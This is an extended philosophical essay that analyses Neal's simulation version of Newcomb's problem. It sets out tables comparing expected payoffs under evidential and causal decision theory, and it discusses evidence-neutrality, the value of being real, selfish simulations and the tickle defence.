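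Weatherson describes two further difficulties that arise with large numbers. In one, a student called Dakota learns that Dr. Evil has placed her and her duplicates in a thousand coloured cells. The colours run from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, in steps too small to notice. If Dakota must give equal credence to any two neighbouring cells, she must give equal credence to all of them, although she can see that her own walls are green. The same would happen with a long series of simulations, each with slightly paler banknotes than the last. Weatherson suggests repairing this by counting two positions as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same other positions.

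The other difficulty, which is harder to avoid, arises if there are infinitely many duplicates. Equal credence then gives each of them a probability of zero, and these zeros don't add up to one. The indifference principle therefore conflicts with countable additivity, a standard axiom that the probabilities of separate possibilities add up even when there are infinitely many of them. Weatherson thinks this is good evidence against the principle as a general rule. A defender could limit the principle to cases with a known, finite number of participants, which would include all of Neal's.

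### Do they choose by the same process?

The real and simulated participants can have the same evidence and still choose differently, because the choice also depends on how each of them processes it. Suppose rounding in the computer's arithmetic makes the simulated participant slightly less likely to change its mind at the last minute, and most such changes are from one box to two. Even if both participants have the same thoughts until the final second, the simulated one will take one box slightly more often. Taking two boxes is then weak evidence that you are real, as it was in the example of the less tempting banknotes.

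An exact copy would remove this problem. Neal notes that a predictor could easily copy an AI running on a standard digital computer, and could predict its choice perfectly by running the copy in the same artificial environment. Some inaccuracy is unavoidable with human beings, but that is no reason to expect as many errors in one direction as in the other.

You might have no idea which way the simulation errs. Suppose one participant takes one box with probability 60% and the other with probability 50%, and you think the real and simulated participants are equally likely to have the higher figure. On average, you are then 55% likely to take one box in either position, and neutrality holds exactly. This result depends on your ignorance, which is what Weatherson objects to. He would say that having no evidence of a bias is different from having evidence that there is none. If you can't assign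 a probability to each direction of bias, then even a definite starting credence of 1/2 spreads out to a range from about 0.455 to about 0.545 after you take one box. His criticism is therefore a stronger objection to the premise of same process than to the premise of equal credence, where a range of credences could stay the same after you choose.

A record of past participants that listed the simulated choices beside the real ones would help you rule out a bias. Suppose the record covers 1,000 people, 100 of whom chose differently from their simulations, 50 in each direction. Chance could easily hide a true difference of up to about 2 percentage points between the rates of error in the two directions. If the two options are equally common, a difference of that size would shift your credence in being real by about 0.01. With a balanced record of this length, you could therefore treat your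 choice as almost uninformative, provided that you were no different from the people in the record.

That proviso is demanding. Suppose that half of all participants lean towards one box and take one box 80% of the time, while the other half lean towards two and take one box 20% of the time. The predictor can measure which way you lean, but not the small accidents that sometimes make you do the opposite. The simulation fills in each unmeasured detail with its most typical value, so it always follows your leaning. This predictor is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, and its errors in the two directions are equally common. But if you know that you lean towards one box, you know that the simulated you will take one box. So if you take two, you can be certain that you are real. If you take one, your credence in being real falls to 0.8/1.8, or about 0.444.

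You would therefore also need to know how the simulation handles what the predictor can't measure. Neal mentions that the predictor might naturally represent such gaps with randomness. If the simulation draws the missing details at random, in the proportions in which they really occur, the simulated you will also take one box 80% of the time. Your choice is then no evidence of which participant you are, even if you know which way you lean. (With either method, knowing your leaning violates Neal's requirement that nothing you know about yourself should change the predictor's accuracy.) But the predictor is right only 68% of the time with random details, compared with 80% with typical ones, so a predictor who runs a single simulation and wants to be right as often as possible has a reason to use typical details, which break neutrality.

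## How the constraint fixes the expected value of each choice

If your choice leaves your credence in being real at 1/2, you need only one other number, the predictor's accuracy R, to calculate each option's expected value under EDT. Neal does this in equations 48 to 66 of his paper and then compares the result with what you should do under CDT.

### The probability of each state

R is also the probability that the other participant makes the same choice as you, so the other chooses differently with probability 1 − R. If you are real, this follows from the definition of accuracy. If you are simulated, it follows from Neal's assumption that, with a good simulation, each participant's choice predicts the other's equally well.

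The probability of each state, given your choice, is a product of two factors. For the state in which you are real and the simulated participant takes one box, Neal's equation 52 says (leaving out the background knowledge B):

Pr(W & S₁ given D₁) = Pr(W given D₁) × Pr(S₁ given D₁ & W) = 1/2 × R

The first equality follows from a rule of probability, so it holds whatever you believe. In the second, Neal uses evidence-neutrality to replace Pr(W given D₁) with 1/2. He makes the same kind of replacement in equations 53 to 59 for the other states and the other option. The table below lists the resulting probabilities alongside what the real participant receives.

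| State | Probability if you take one box | Payoff if you take one box | Probability if you take two | Payoff if you take two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are real, the simulation takes one | R/2 | $1,000,000 | (1 − R)/2 | $1,001,000 |
| You are real, the simulation takes two | (1 − R)/2 | $0 | R/2 | $1,000 |
| You are simulated, the real participant takes one | R/2 | $1,000,000 | (1 − R)/2 | $0 |
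| You are simulated, the real participant takes two | (1 − R)/2 | $1,001,000 | R/2 | $1,000 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up gives the expected value of each option:

- one box: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R)/2 × $1,001,000
- both boxes: R × $1,000 + (1 − R)/2 × $1,001,000

The final term is the same in both lines, so taking one box is worth R × $999,000 more than taking both.

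With R = 0.99, each state in which the participants match has a probability of 0.495, and each state in which they differ has a probability of 0.005. Taking one box is worth $990,000 from the matches and $5,005 from the mismatches, or $995,005 in total. Taking both boxes is worth $990 from the matches and the same $5,005 from the mismatches, or $5,995. The difference is $989,010, which is 0.99 × $999,000.

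At this accuracy, neutrality affects the amounts but not which option is better. If you knew you were real, taking one box would be worth $990,000 and taking both would be worth $11,000. If you knew you were simulated, they would be worth $1,000,010 and $990. Neal's totals average the two cases with equal weights. If your choice were instead evidence about which participant you are, the weights could be unequal and differ between the options. Taking one box would still be worth at least $990,000 and taking both at most $11,000, as long as the other participant matched you 99% of the time in either position. With or without neutrality, taking one box is better for any R above 0.5005. Below that, which option is better can depend on the weights.

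### Why one box wins at any accuracy above zero

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, an evidential decision theorist takes one box only if R is higher than 0.5005. In the simulation version, R × $999,000 is positive for every R above zero, so there is no such threshold.

The threshold exists in the ordinary problem because the predictor's mistakes hurt one-boxers and help two-boxers. When the prediction is wrong, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,001,000. When it is right, one-boxers get $999,000 more than two-boxers. Taking one box is therefore better only if the predictor is right at least slightly more often than it is wrong.

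When you might be the simulation, prediction errors no longer give either option an advantage. If you take one box and the other participant takes both, the real participant gets nothing if you are real and $1,001,000 if you are simulated. With even odds of being either, the average is $500,500. If you take both and the other participant takes one, the two payoffs are reversed, so the average is again $500,500. The options therefore differ in expected value only because of the cases where your choices match, which occur with probability R. A match is worth $1,000,000 if you each take one box and $1,000 if you each take two.

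You can also split the advantage of taking one box according to which participant you might be:

- from possibly being real: R × $1,000,000 − $500,500
- from possibly being simulated: $500,500 − R × $1,000

| Accuracy R | From possibly being real | From possibly being simulated | Total advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $489,500 | $499,510 | $989,010 |
| 0.7 | $199,500 | $499,800 | $699,300 |
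| 0.5 | −$500 | $500,000 | $499,500 |
| 0.1 | −$400,500 | $500,400 | $99,900 |
| 0 | −$500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |

The amount from possibly being real is half of one-boxing's advantage in the ordinary problem, so it also turns negative when R falls below 0.5005. But the amount from possibly being simulated stays close to $500,000, because if you are simulated, your choice determines whether the opaque box is full, and the other participant's choice affects only whether the real participant also takes the $1,000. The amount from possibly being simulated therefore outweighs the loss from possibly being real until R reaches zero, when the two cancel.

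The cancellation at zero depends on your having a credence of 1/2 in being real. If neutrality held but that credence were 0.8, the case in which you are real would count four times as much as the case in which you are simulated. An evidential decision theorist would then take one box only if R were above about 0.375. As the credence approaches one, the threshold rises back toward 0.5005.

The value of each choice also depends on where the mistakes come from. Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation that is good enough to leave you unsure who you are but only 70% accurate. The careless assistant, who fills the boxes wrongly 30% of the time although both participants always choose alike, is a more plausible source of such errors. But Neal's formula doesn't apply to that case, because it assumes that the prediction is whatever the simulated participant chose. The assistant's mistakes hurt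 one-boxers and help two-boxers whichever participant you are, so taking one box is worth $700,000 and taking both is worth $301,000, as in the ordinary problem. The difference is $399,000, compared with the $699,300 that the formula gives for R = 0.7, and the threshold is again 0.5005.

### The calculation under causal decision theory

Under CDT, you compare what your act would cause in each state, weighted by how probable the state is before you take account of your choice. This could be complicated, because the states include what the other participant does. Neal avoids the difficulty by working out the difference between the two options directly. Taking one box costs $1,000 if you are real and gains $1,000,000 if you are simulated, whatever the other participant does, so you need only your credence in being real:

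1/2 × (−$1,000) + 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

A causal decision theorist should take one box, and the advantage of doing so is the same for every R. Your credence that you are real need not be exactly 1/2. With these payoffs, taking one box is better unless that credence is above about 99.9%.

This calculation uses only your credence in being real before you take account of your choice, so it does not depend on evidence-neutrality. Neutrality ensures that an evidential decision theorist starts from the same credence.

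Neal wrote about the idea in 2006 but did not quantify the advantage. Cooper and colleagues published the figure of $499,500 in 2024. A mathematics student made a similar calculation in the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, assuming an even chance that the other participant takes one box. Taking one box is then worth $750,250 and taking both is worth $250,750. The difference is again $499,500, and it would be the same whatever the probability that the other participant takes one box.

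One reader of the post objected that this is not really CDT, because it lets your choice affect a prediction already made. The student replied that the simulated participant decides before the predictor fills the box and the real participant decides afterwards, so each choice affects only what comes after it. You don't know whether your choice comes before or after the predictor fills the box, but such uncertainty is common. For example, you might email a colleague some advice without knowing whether she has already made her decision. Your email can affect the decision only if she hasn't made it yet, and a causal decision theorist can easily weigh both possibilities.

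The case of the careless assistant shows that Neal's claim that CDT favours one box "for any value of R" also has a limit. If the assistant makes a mistake 30% of the time, a simulated participant who takes one box raises the chance of a full box from 30% to 70%, which is worth $400,000. The advantage of taking one box under CDT then falls to $199,500. It would disappear if the assistant made enough mistakes to bring R down to 0.5005.

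### Why the evidential advantage is nearly twice the causal one

For a nearly perfect predictor, taking one box is better by almost $999,000 under EDT and by $499,500 under CDT. Neal explains that the CDT figure is the benefit of one participant's choosing one box, and that there are two participants. If both take one box, the total benefit over both taking two is 2 × $499,500, or $999,000.

You can check this by changing the choices one at a time. If both participants take two boxes, the real participant gets $1,000. If the simulated participant switches to one box, the real participant gains $1,000,000. If the real participant then switches too, he or she loses $1,000, so the two switches together are worth $999,000. You make only one of the switches and don't know which, so under CDT you average their values.

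Neal also shows how to find the figure for other levels of accuracy. Since he takes all the probabilities to be the same whether you are real or simulated, he averages the payoffs for the two positions:

| | The other participant takes one box | The other participant takes two |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $500,500 |
| You take two boxes | $500,500 | $1,000 |

Taking one box is better by $499,500 in both columns, so it dominates. The table also shows that it is worth $499,500 to you if the other participant takes one box, whatever you do yourself. Under CDT, you count only the effect of your own choice. Under EDT, you also count your choice as evidence about the other participant's. The probability that the other participant takes one box is R if you take one and 1 − R if you take two, a difference of 2R − 1. The evidential advantage of taking one box is therefore

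$499,500 + (2R − 1) × $499,500 = R × $999,000

With R = 0.99, the effect of your own choice contributes $499,500 and the evidence about the other participant contributes $489,510.

Suppose you are 99% confident, before considering your own choice, that the other participant will take one box. Taking one box is then worth $995,005 under CDT, the same as under EDT with R = 0.99. But taking both is worth $495,505 under CDT and $5,995 under EDT, because a causal decision theorist who considers taking both boxes still expects the other participant to take one, while an evidential decision theorist expects the other participant to take both as well.

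When R is 1/2, the probability that the other participant takes one box is 1/2 whatever you choose. Your choice is then no evidence about the other participant's choice or about which participant you are, so EDT and CDT should agree. Neal's formulas for EDT give $750,250 for one box and $250,750 for both, as do the forum post's assumptions under CDT. The separate contributions to the advantage of taking one box also match, at −$500 from possibly being real and $500,000 from possibly being simulated. When R is below 1/2, taking one box is evidence that the other participant takes both, and the advantage of taking one box is smaller under EDT than under CDT.

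This calculation treats the participants as two people making two decisions, which are likely to match if the simulation is good. Cooper and colleagues say that you may influence the prediction or the act in front of the boxes, but never both. They contrast this with theories on which a single decision determines what every copy of you does. On such a theory, if the simulation were an exact copy, choosing one box would be worth the full $999,000, even if you knew who you were.

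### What the agreement implies for the two theories

Since you should take one box under either theory, Neal concludes that the simulation version of Newcomb's problem doesn't directly help us judge which theory is correct. But it may weaken one argument for EDT. Many people feel that it would be foolish to take both boxes when the predictor is almost never wrong, and defenders of EDT can cite this intuition as evidence for their theory. If Neal is right that only simulation can make a predictor almost perfect, a causal decision theorist should also take one box in the cases where one-boxing seems most obviously right, so the intuition no longer favours EDT.

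Aaronson's view fits this argument. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he describes himself as a one-boxer, but says the only justification that makes sense to him is that you might be the simulation, and so might affect the prediction in an ordinary causal way. Most people who favour one box have probably not thought of this, so an evidential decision theorist could say their intuition must rest on something else, such as the observation that one-boxers end up rich. Neal's argument shows that the intuition could be correct even if CDT is the right theory, but it doesn't explain why people have it.

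The argument also does not address any intuition in favour of one-boxing when the predictor is only moderately accurate. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take only one. Philosophers often set the accuracy at 90%, which Neal thinks is high enough for many people to find one-boxing intuitively right. If the predictor relies on categories of people rather than simulation, the two theories still conflict.

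Neal therefore needs a separate argument for taking both boxes when the predictor uses categories. Part of it is what he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. Everyone's opaque box contains $1,000,000 if most people in the population would take one box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose you know that either 80% or 20% of people are one-boxers, but not which, and you regard yourself as typical. Taking one box then makes you 80% confident that the opaque box is full, so an evidential decision theorist would take one. Yet two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, because everyone's opaque box has the same contents. Neal thinks that people who see this will favour taking both boxes, and that the same causal reasoning applies to the standard problem. He suspects that some people would still take one box, so the example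 may not persuade anyone who already accepts EDT.

Neal makes a similar point about functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed as an alternative to EDT and CDT. Their theory says you should take one box, because you are choosing what your decision procedure outputs, and an accurate predictor's model of you runs the same procedure. Neal replies that a model accurate enough for this argument would be conscious, and that a causal decision theorist would then take one box anyway. He concedes that some models might be too accurate to count as prediction by category but not accurate enough to be conscious. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to say whether such models are possible. If they are, functional decision theory might still have an advantage over CDT in those cases.

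You can also know exactly who you are in a case of near-perfect correlation. Neal describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two people can either give the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for themselves. Suppose the other person is an atom-for-atom copy of you, except that you have different names and each know your own. Under EDT you should give the money, because your copy will almost certainly do the same. Under CDT you should take the $1,000, because you can't affect what your copy does. Neal favours taking the $1,000 in ordinary versions of this dilemma, partly because the other person is no better a guide to your choice than to the choice of anyone else of the same type. That reason doesn't apply when the other person is your copy. A defender of EDT can therefore still appeal to intuitions about near-perfect correlation by using an example in which you know which copy you are.

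## When it matters to you whether you are the real participant

The calculations so far have counted only money. But the real participant leaves the room and lives on, while the predictor presumably switches the simulation off soon after the simulation has chosen. You may therefore care a great deal about being real, whatever you find in the boxes. Let L be the dollar value you place on being real. Assume for now that you also want the real participant to get as much money as possible, even if you turn out to be the simulation.

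### Why the value of being real cancels out

Under EDT, you add L to the payoff in every state in which you are real. If V(D₁) and V(D₂) are the expected values in money alone, the options are now worth:

- one box: V(D₁) + L × Pr(W given D₁)
- both boxes: V(D₂) + L × Pr(W given D₂)

Under evidence-neutrality, both probabilities equal Pr(W), so you add the same amount to each option and the difference between them is still V(D₁) − V(D₂). In Neal's main case the amount is L/2, and taking one box is still better by R × $999,000. For example, with R = 0.99 and L = $10 million, taking one box is worth $5,995,005 and taking both is worth $5,005,995. The difference is $989,010, the same as when L is zero.

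The cancellation doesn't depend on the figure of 1/2, but it does require L to be the same whatever you choose and whatever the boxes contain. If you valued the money itself more when you were the one who could spend it, that extra value would depend on your choice and would not cancel.

Under CDT, L cancels with or without neutrality, because you use Pr(W) for both options.

### When taking both boxes is good news

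In the biased simulation, where the banknotes look slightly less tempting than in the real room, your credence in being real is 5/11 if you take one box and 5/9 if you take both. Taking both boxes therefore raises it by 10/99, or about 0.101, compared with taking one. In money alone, taking one box is worth $1,000,091 and taking both is worth $112,111. Adding L to the states in which you are real gives:

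| Value of being real, L | Taking one box | Taking both boxes | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,091 | $112,111 | $887,980 |
| $5,000,000 | $3,272,818 | $2,889,889 | $382,929 |
| $8,791,000 | $4,996,000 | $4,996,000 | $0 |
| $20,000,000 | $10,091,000 | $11,223,222 | −$1,132,222 |

An evidential decision theorist switches to taking two boxes once L exceeds $8,791,000, which is a reasonable value to put on the rest of your life. Under CDT, taking one box is better by $499,500 for every L.

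A higher proportion of two-boxers than of one-boxers are real, but no choice can make you real.

The smaller the bias, the larger L must be before EDT switches to taking both boxes. If only 1% of simulations differ from the real participant, all in the same direction, and the chance that both take one box is still 50%, the switch comes when L is about $98.9 million. But if you valued being real above any sum of money, even the slightest bias would determine what EDT recommends. If the bias ran the other way, taking one box would be evidence that you were real, and L would add to its advantage.

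### The charge of managing the news

Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theorists follow an irrational policy of "managing the news", and he compared them to ostriches. He meant that they choose an act because it would be good to learn that they had done it, even if it improves nothing. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, trace the dispute to whether you should treat your act as evidence about facts it can't influence, such as whether you are real. If you take both boxes in the biased simulation because of L, you give up about $888,000 in expected money for evidence about something already settled.

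The standard defence is that EDT uses the right probabilities. To know how well things will go if you take both boxes, you should consider only the cases where you do, and you are real in five-ninths of those. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, quotes the evidential decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who saw no real difference between preferring an act and preferring the news of it, because "you make the news". This does not amount to self-deception either. A pill that made you feel certain of being real would have no value under EDT, since taking it would be no evidence that you were.

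The essay *Can you control the past* defends acting on such evidence with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a deterministic program, which receive identical inputs in separate rooms. Whatever one copy writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. Each copy gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. A causal decision theorist who is 99% sure that the other copy will defect values cooperating at only $10,000, although a copy that cooperates is certain to get $1 million. The essay's author thinks it silly to base the choice on a payoff you shouldn't expect. To the objection that the news is already fixed, the author replies that the future is also fixed in a deterministic world, and people still sensibly make sandwiches when they want one.

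This defence is less convincing when the news is about being real. Mutual cooperation makes both programs richer. But if both participants take two boxes because of L, one is still real and the other simulated, and the real one leaves with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Only mismatched choices reveal which participant you are, so one participant gets good news exactly when the other gets bad news.

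Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem is a poor test of Lewis's charge, because functional decision theorists also take one box, for reasons that have nothing to do with managing news. They offer another case that involves uncertainty about where you are. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that is red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads, and otherwise green. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. After each round, they erase his memory of it. John knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

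If John never pays, he sees an average of 1.8 red lights after tails and 0.2 after heads, so on seeing red he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he always pays, the averages are 1.89 and 0.29, and his confidence should be only about 86.7%. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays, if the torture matters enough compared with a dollar. But paying only makes red lights more frequent, and those who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't. Some halfers would reject this calculation, but Isaacs and Levinstein show that all the major views of self-locating belief support it if one of the two lights is always bright and the other dim, in random order.

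The biased simulation is a weaker case against EDT than John's case in one respect. Evidential decision theorists often point out that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, and they could similarly say that two-boxers in the biased simulation are more often real. They can't say this about John's case, where those who pay do no better than anyone else. A causal decision theorist can reply that every real participant survives whatever they choose, and no simulated one does. The biased simulation also passes the test that Newcomb's problem fails, because functional decision theorists would ignore L too, since neither your act nor the output of your decision procedure affects which participant is real.

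Some defenders of EDT would deny that you learn anything from the choice itself. On Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", you can feel your inclinations before you act, and once you have taken them into account, you learn nothing more from the act. If you could feel how strongly the banknotes tempted you, you could use that to judge whether you were real. Your choice might then add no further evidence, in which case L would cancel again. But Gallow points out that people don't always have such access to their own minds. For example, the banknotes might affect only the last step of your deliberation.

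Gallow thinks you should consider what your act tells you about how much good you can do, but disregard what it tells you about the goods the world has already provided. On his theory, you ask how much better each act would be than the alternative, given that you choose it. In the biased simulation, if you take one box, your credence in being simulated is 6/11, and you expect to do $545,000 better than if you had taken both. If you take both, you expect to do about $443,889 worse than if you had taken one. His theory therefore favours taking one box. L makes no difference, because you would have it, or lack it, whichever option you took. So you can treat your choice as evidence about who you are without giving up money for the comforting news that you are real.

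### A simulation that cares only about itself

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument for one-boxing may fail if the simulated participant doesn't care about the real one. Suppose you wouldn't care what the real participant gets if you were the simulation. Both options would then be equally good for you in that case, because the predictor will switch you off whatever you choose. Neal says you should then decide as if you were real, which means taking one box under EDT and two under CDT.

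With neutrality and a credence of 1/2 in being real, the advantage of taking one box under EDT is

1/2 × [R × $1,000,000 − $1,000 − (1 − R) × $1,000,000] = R × $1,000,000 − $500,500

Under EDT, the expected advantage of taking one box is positive only if R is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in the ordinary problem. A different credence in being real would change the size of the advantage but not the threshold. Under CDT, taking one box loses an expected $500 and has no expected benefit, so you take both. The two theories therefore agree in Neal's main case because the simulated participant cares about the real one, not because of neutrality.

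Under EDT, though, you need neutrality to justify deciding as if you were real. In the biased simulation, if you knew you were real, taking one box would be worth $1,000,000 and taking both would be worth $201,000, so you would take one box however large L was. But you don't know this, and your choice is evidence about it. If you care only about yourself, the options are worth:

- one box: 5/11 × ($1,000,000 + L)
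- both boxes: 5/9 × ($201,000 + L)

For a selfish participant, taking both boxes is better once L exceeds $3,394,500. The threshold is much higher, at $8,791,000, for someone who also cares about the real participant, because a selfish simulation gets nothing from filling the box for someone else. Under CDT, you can always decide as if you were real, since your choice doesn't change the probability you assign to being real.

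### Is such indifference coherent?

Neal doubts that a simulated participant could coherently be so selfish. It would have to care about "me" as separate from people who resemble it, however closely. But Neal argues that because who you are changes from minute to minute, this attitude would also leave you with no concern for your future self. All the effects of your decisions lie in the future, so such an egoist would have nothing to be selfish about.

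An egoist can answer that they care about their future self because it will develop from their present self, not because the two are alike. The real participant doesn't develop from the simulation. Both come from the person in the examination room, and the simulation ends when the predictor switches it off. An egoist can therefore care only about what happens to whichever of the two they are, without contradicting themselves.

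Thinking alike also doesn't give two selfish participants the same goals. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Both nationalists state the same preference, but each favors a different country, just as each copy favors itself. Your uncertainty about which participant you are gives you a reason to consider what happens if you are real, but it doesn't explain why you should care about the real participant if you are the simulated one.

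Neal's argument is more persuasive if your concern for your future self depends on shared memories and character. The real participant will have all of the simulation's memories except those from its few minutes of deliberation. If you knew you were about to forget the last ten minutes, you would probably still care what happened to you tomorrow. Armstrong notes that selfishness is not clearly defined, and that a psychological version and a physical version lead to different decisions. Being selfish in the physical sense may be unusual for a simulated participant, but Neal hasn't shown that it is incoherent.

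Under CDT, however, indifference to the real participant's money changes what you should do only if it is almost total. Suppose that, if you are the simulation, you value each dollar the real participant gets at k dollars. With a credence of 1/2 in being real, taking one box has an expected cost of $500 and an expected benefit of k × $500,000, so it is better whenever k is above 0.001, or a tenth of a cent per dollar. Under EDT with neutrality, the accuracy required for taking one box falls as k rises, from 0.5005 when k is zero to about 0.25 when k is one-half and zero when k is one.

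## Whether the constraint is consistent with predicting your own choice

While you deliberate, you usually have some idea of what you will choose. You may feel drawn to one box from the start, or remember that you have always defended taking two. Neal's calculation for the simulation case does not include your confidence in your own choice. But if you also give equal credence to being either participant in every possible world, his assumptions are consistent with only one level of confidence.

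Let *a* be your credence that the real participant will take one box, and suppose that the predictor is right with the same probability R about people who take one box and people who take two. The two kinds of mismatch then have these probabilities:

- only the real participant takes one box: *a* × (1 − R)
- only the simulated participant takes one box: (1 − *a*) × (1 − R)

Evidence-neutrality holds only if these are equal. If R is below one, this requires *a* = 1 − *a*, so *a* = 1/2, which means you think the real participant is equally likely to take one box or two.

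Your credence that you yourself will take one box is slightly different, because you may be the simulation. It is *a* × R + (1 − R)/2, which is 0.896 when *a* is 0.9 and R is 0.99. But the credence is also 1/2 when *a* is 1/2, so neutrality requires you to be exactly undecided about your own choice.

The same result follows from an equation that Neal uses for a different puzzle, Newcomb insurance, in which you choose your boxes and then bet on whether the prediction was right. If q is your credence that the participant will take one box, your credence that the predictor expected this should be

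p = R × q + (1 − R) × (1 − q)

In the simulation case, the prediction is the simulated participant's choice, so neutrality requires p = q. With R below one, p equals q only when q is 1/2, so neutrality failed in the earlier example, where 80 out of 100 participants took one box.

### Acting out of character

With R = 0.99 and even credence in the two positions, your credence in being real after each choice depends on *a* as follows:

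| Credence that the real participant takes one box, *a* | Credence in being real if you take one | Credence in being real if you take two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.502 | 0.481 |
| 0.99 | 0.502 | 0.336 |
| 0.999 | 0.503 | 0.083 |

To see where the last figure comes from, imagine 100,000 real participants, of whom 99,900 take one box. The simulation gets 1% of these wrong, so 999 of them have simulations that take two boxes. Of the 100 real participants who take two boxes, 99 have simulations that do the same. In total, 1,098 simulated participants take two boxes but only 100 real ones do. So if you take two boxes, you are probably a simulation that got its real participant's choice wrong.

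Someone could start deliberating exactly undecided, but would not stay that way for long. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which you keep adjusting your credences about your own acts as you learn which act looks better. Both EDT and CDT favour one box in the simulation case, so anyone who trusts either theory will become more confident of taking one box as they deliberate. If R stays the same for both choices, neutrality fails before they decide.

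For money alone, this hardly matters. When *a* is 0.9, taking one box is better by about $989,214 under EDT, compared with $989,010 under Neal's formula. When *a* is 0.999, the advantage is about $993,974.

### Knowing your own inclination

*a* need not stay at 1/2 just because half of all participants take one box, since you know more about yourself than that. Neal explicitly allows for this. His condition (k) requires that, given your choice, nothing you know should change the predictor's accuracy, and this covers even the progress of your deliberations, such as an initial inclination to take one box.

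Suppose that 10,000 people are inclined to take one box and 9,000 of them do, while another 10,000 are inclined to take two and 9,000 of them do. The simulation chooses differently from the real participant in 180 cases in each group. Here are two ways in which those errors could fall among the people inclined to take one box, with the pattern reversed in the other group:

| | Balanced errors | Equal accuracy |
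|---|---|---|
| Real takes one, simulation takes two | 90 | 162 |
| Real takes two, simulation takes one | 90 | 18 |
| Accuracy for those who take one | 0.99 | 0.982 |
| Accuracy for those who take two | 0.91 | 0.982 |
| Credence in being real if you take one | 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Credence in being real if you take two | 0.5 | 0.466 |

If you don't know your inclination, the balanced-errors and equal-accuracy cases look the same. In both, the predictor is right about 98.2% of one-boxers and 98.2% of two-boxers in the whole population, and your choice is no evidence about which participant you are. The cases differ once you know that you are inclined to take one box. If errors are balanced, neutrality still holds, but condition (k) fails because the predictor's accuracy now depends on your choice. If accuracy is equal, condition (k) still holds, but neutrality fails.

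Neal also states a weaker condition, (k'), to accommodate participants who choose at random. It requires only that nothing you know changes the overall probability that the prediction is correct. The balanced simulation satisfies this, since it is right 98.2% of the time in both groups. Condition (k') is therefore compatible with neutrality however confident you are of your choice. But to calculate expected values under EDT, you need the accuracy for each option, not just the overall accuracy.

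### Different accuracies for the two choices

Let R₁ be the accuracy for people who take one box and R₂ the accuracy for people who take two. The mismatches balance if

*a* × (1 − R₁) = (1 − *a*) × (1 − R₂)

When *a* is 0.9 and R₁ is 0.99, this gives R₂ = 0.91, as in the balanced case above. The simulated participants take one box as often as the real ones do, so each participant's choice predicts the other's equally well. With a credence of 1/2 in being real, the options are worth:

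- one box: R₁ × $1,000,000 + (1 − R₁) × $500,500
- both boxes: R₂ × $1,000 + (1 − R₂) × $500,500

The difference is $999,000 multiplied by the average of R₁ and R₂. Here the average is 0.95, so taking one box is better by $949,050. Neal's formula is the special case in which the two accuracies are equal.

Lewis used the same average for the prisoner's dilemma, where nobody can adjust the accuracies to make them equal. Neal wonders whether supporters of EDT would take one box in an ordinary Newcomb's problem with accuracies of 0.2 for one-boxers and 0.9 for two-boxers. The average, 0.55, is above the threshold of 0.5005, but a one-boxer would have an 80% chance of getting nothing. In the simulation case, these accuracies are compatible with neutrality if *a* is 1/9. Taking one box is then worth $600,400 and taking both $50,950. One-boxing is easier to accept here because a one-boxer whose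 counterpart chooses differently may be the simulation that filled the box.

Neal assumes, mainly for simplicity, that predictions are equally accurate for both choices, and says that the accuracies could differ somewhat. A predictor who uses categories can make them equal by randomising some predictions. But if a simulation errs equally often in each direction, you should expect it to be less accurate for the rarer choice, because the same number of errors is a larger share of a smaller group. If 9,000 of 10,000 participants take one box, 90 errors in each direction are 1% of the one-boxers but 9% of the two-boxers.

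When *a* is 0.999, an accuracy of 0.99 for one-boxers is impossible, because it would require more than 100% of two-boxers to have mismatched simulations. The accuracy for one-boxers must be at least about 0.999, and if it is 0.9999, the accuracy for two-boxers is about 0.9. If you are very confident of your choice, neutrality therefore requires a predictor who is almost never wrong about people who make that choice.

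A predictor could also restore equal accuracy after running a balanced simulation. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty in a random 7.4% of the cases where the simulation takes one box. Its accuracy is then about 0.917 for both choices, down from 0.982 overall. As with the careless assistant's mistakes, your choice still doesn't tell you whether you are the real or the simulated participant, but Neal's formula for the expected values does not apply.

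### Why the tickle defence does not settle the matter

Huttegger illustrates the tickle defence by imagining a tickle in your little finger that you feel only when the opaque box is full. If you know whether you feel it, you learn nothing more about the box from your choice. Eells argued that a rational person always has similar evidence, because whatever the predictor detects must influence the choice through the person's beliefs and desires, which the person can know.

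Suppose this is right, and your inclination accounts for everything your choice has in common with the simulated one. Each participant is inclined to take one box and independently does so with probability 0.9. The simulation then takes one box 90% of the time whatever the real participant does, so the accuracy is 0.9 for one-boxers and 0.1 for two-boxers. The two kinds of mismatch are equally likely, at 9% each, so neutrality holds. The average accuracy is 0.5, so the advantage of taking one box under EDT is $499,500, the same as under CDT. But condition (k) fails, because knowing your inclination makes the accuracy depend heavily on your choice.

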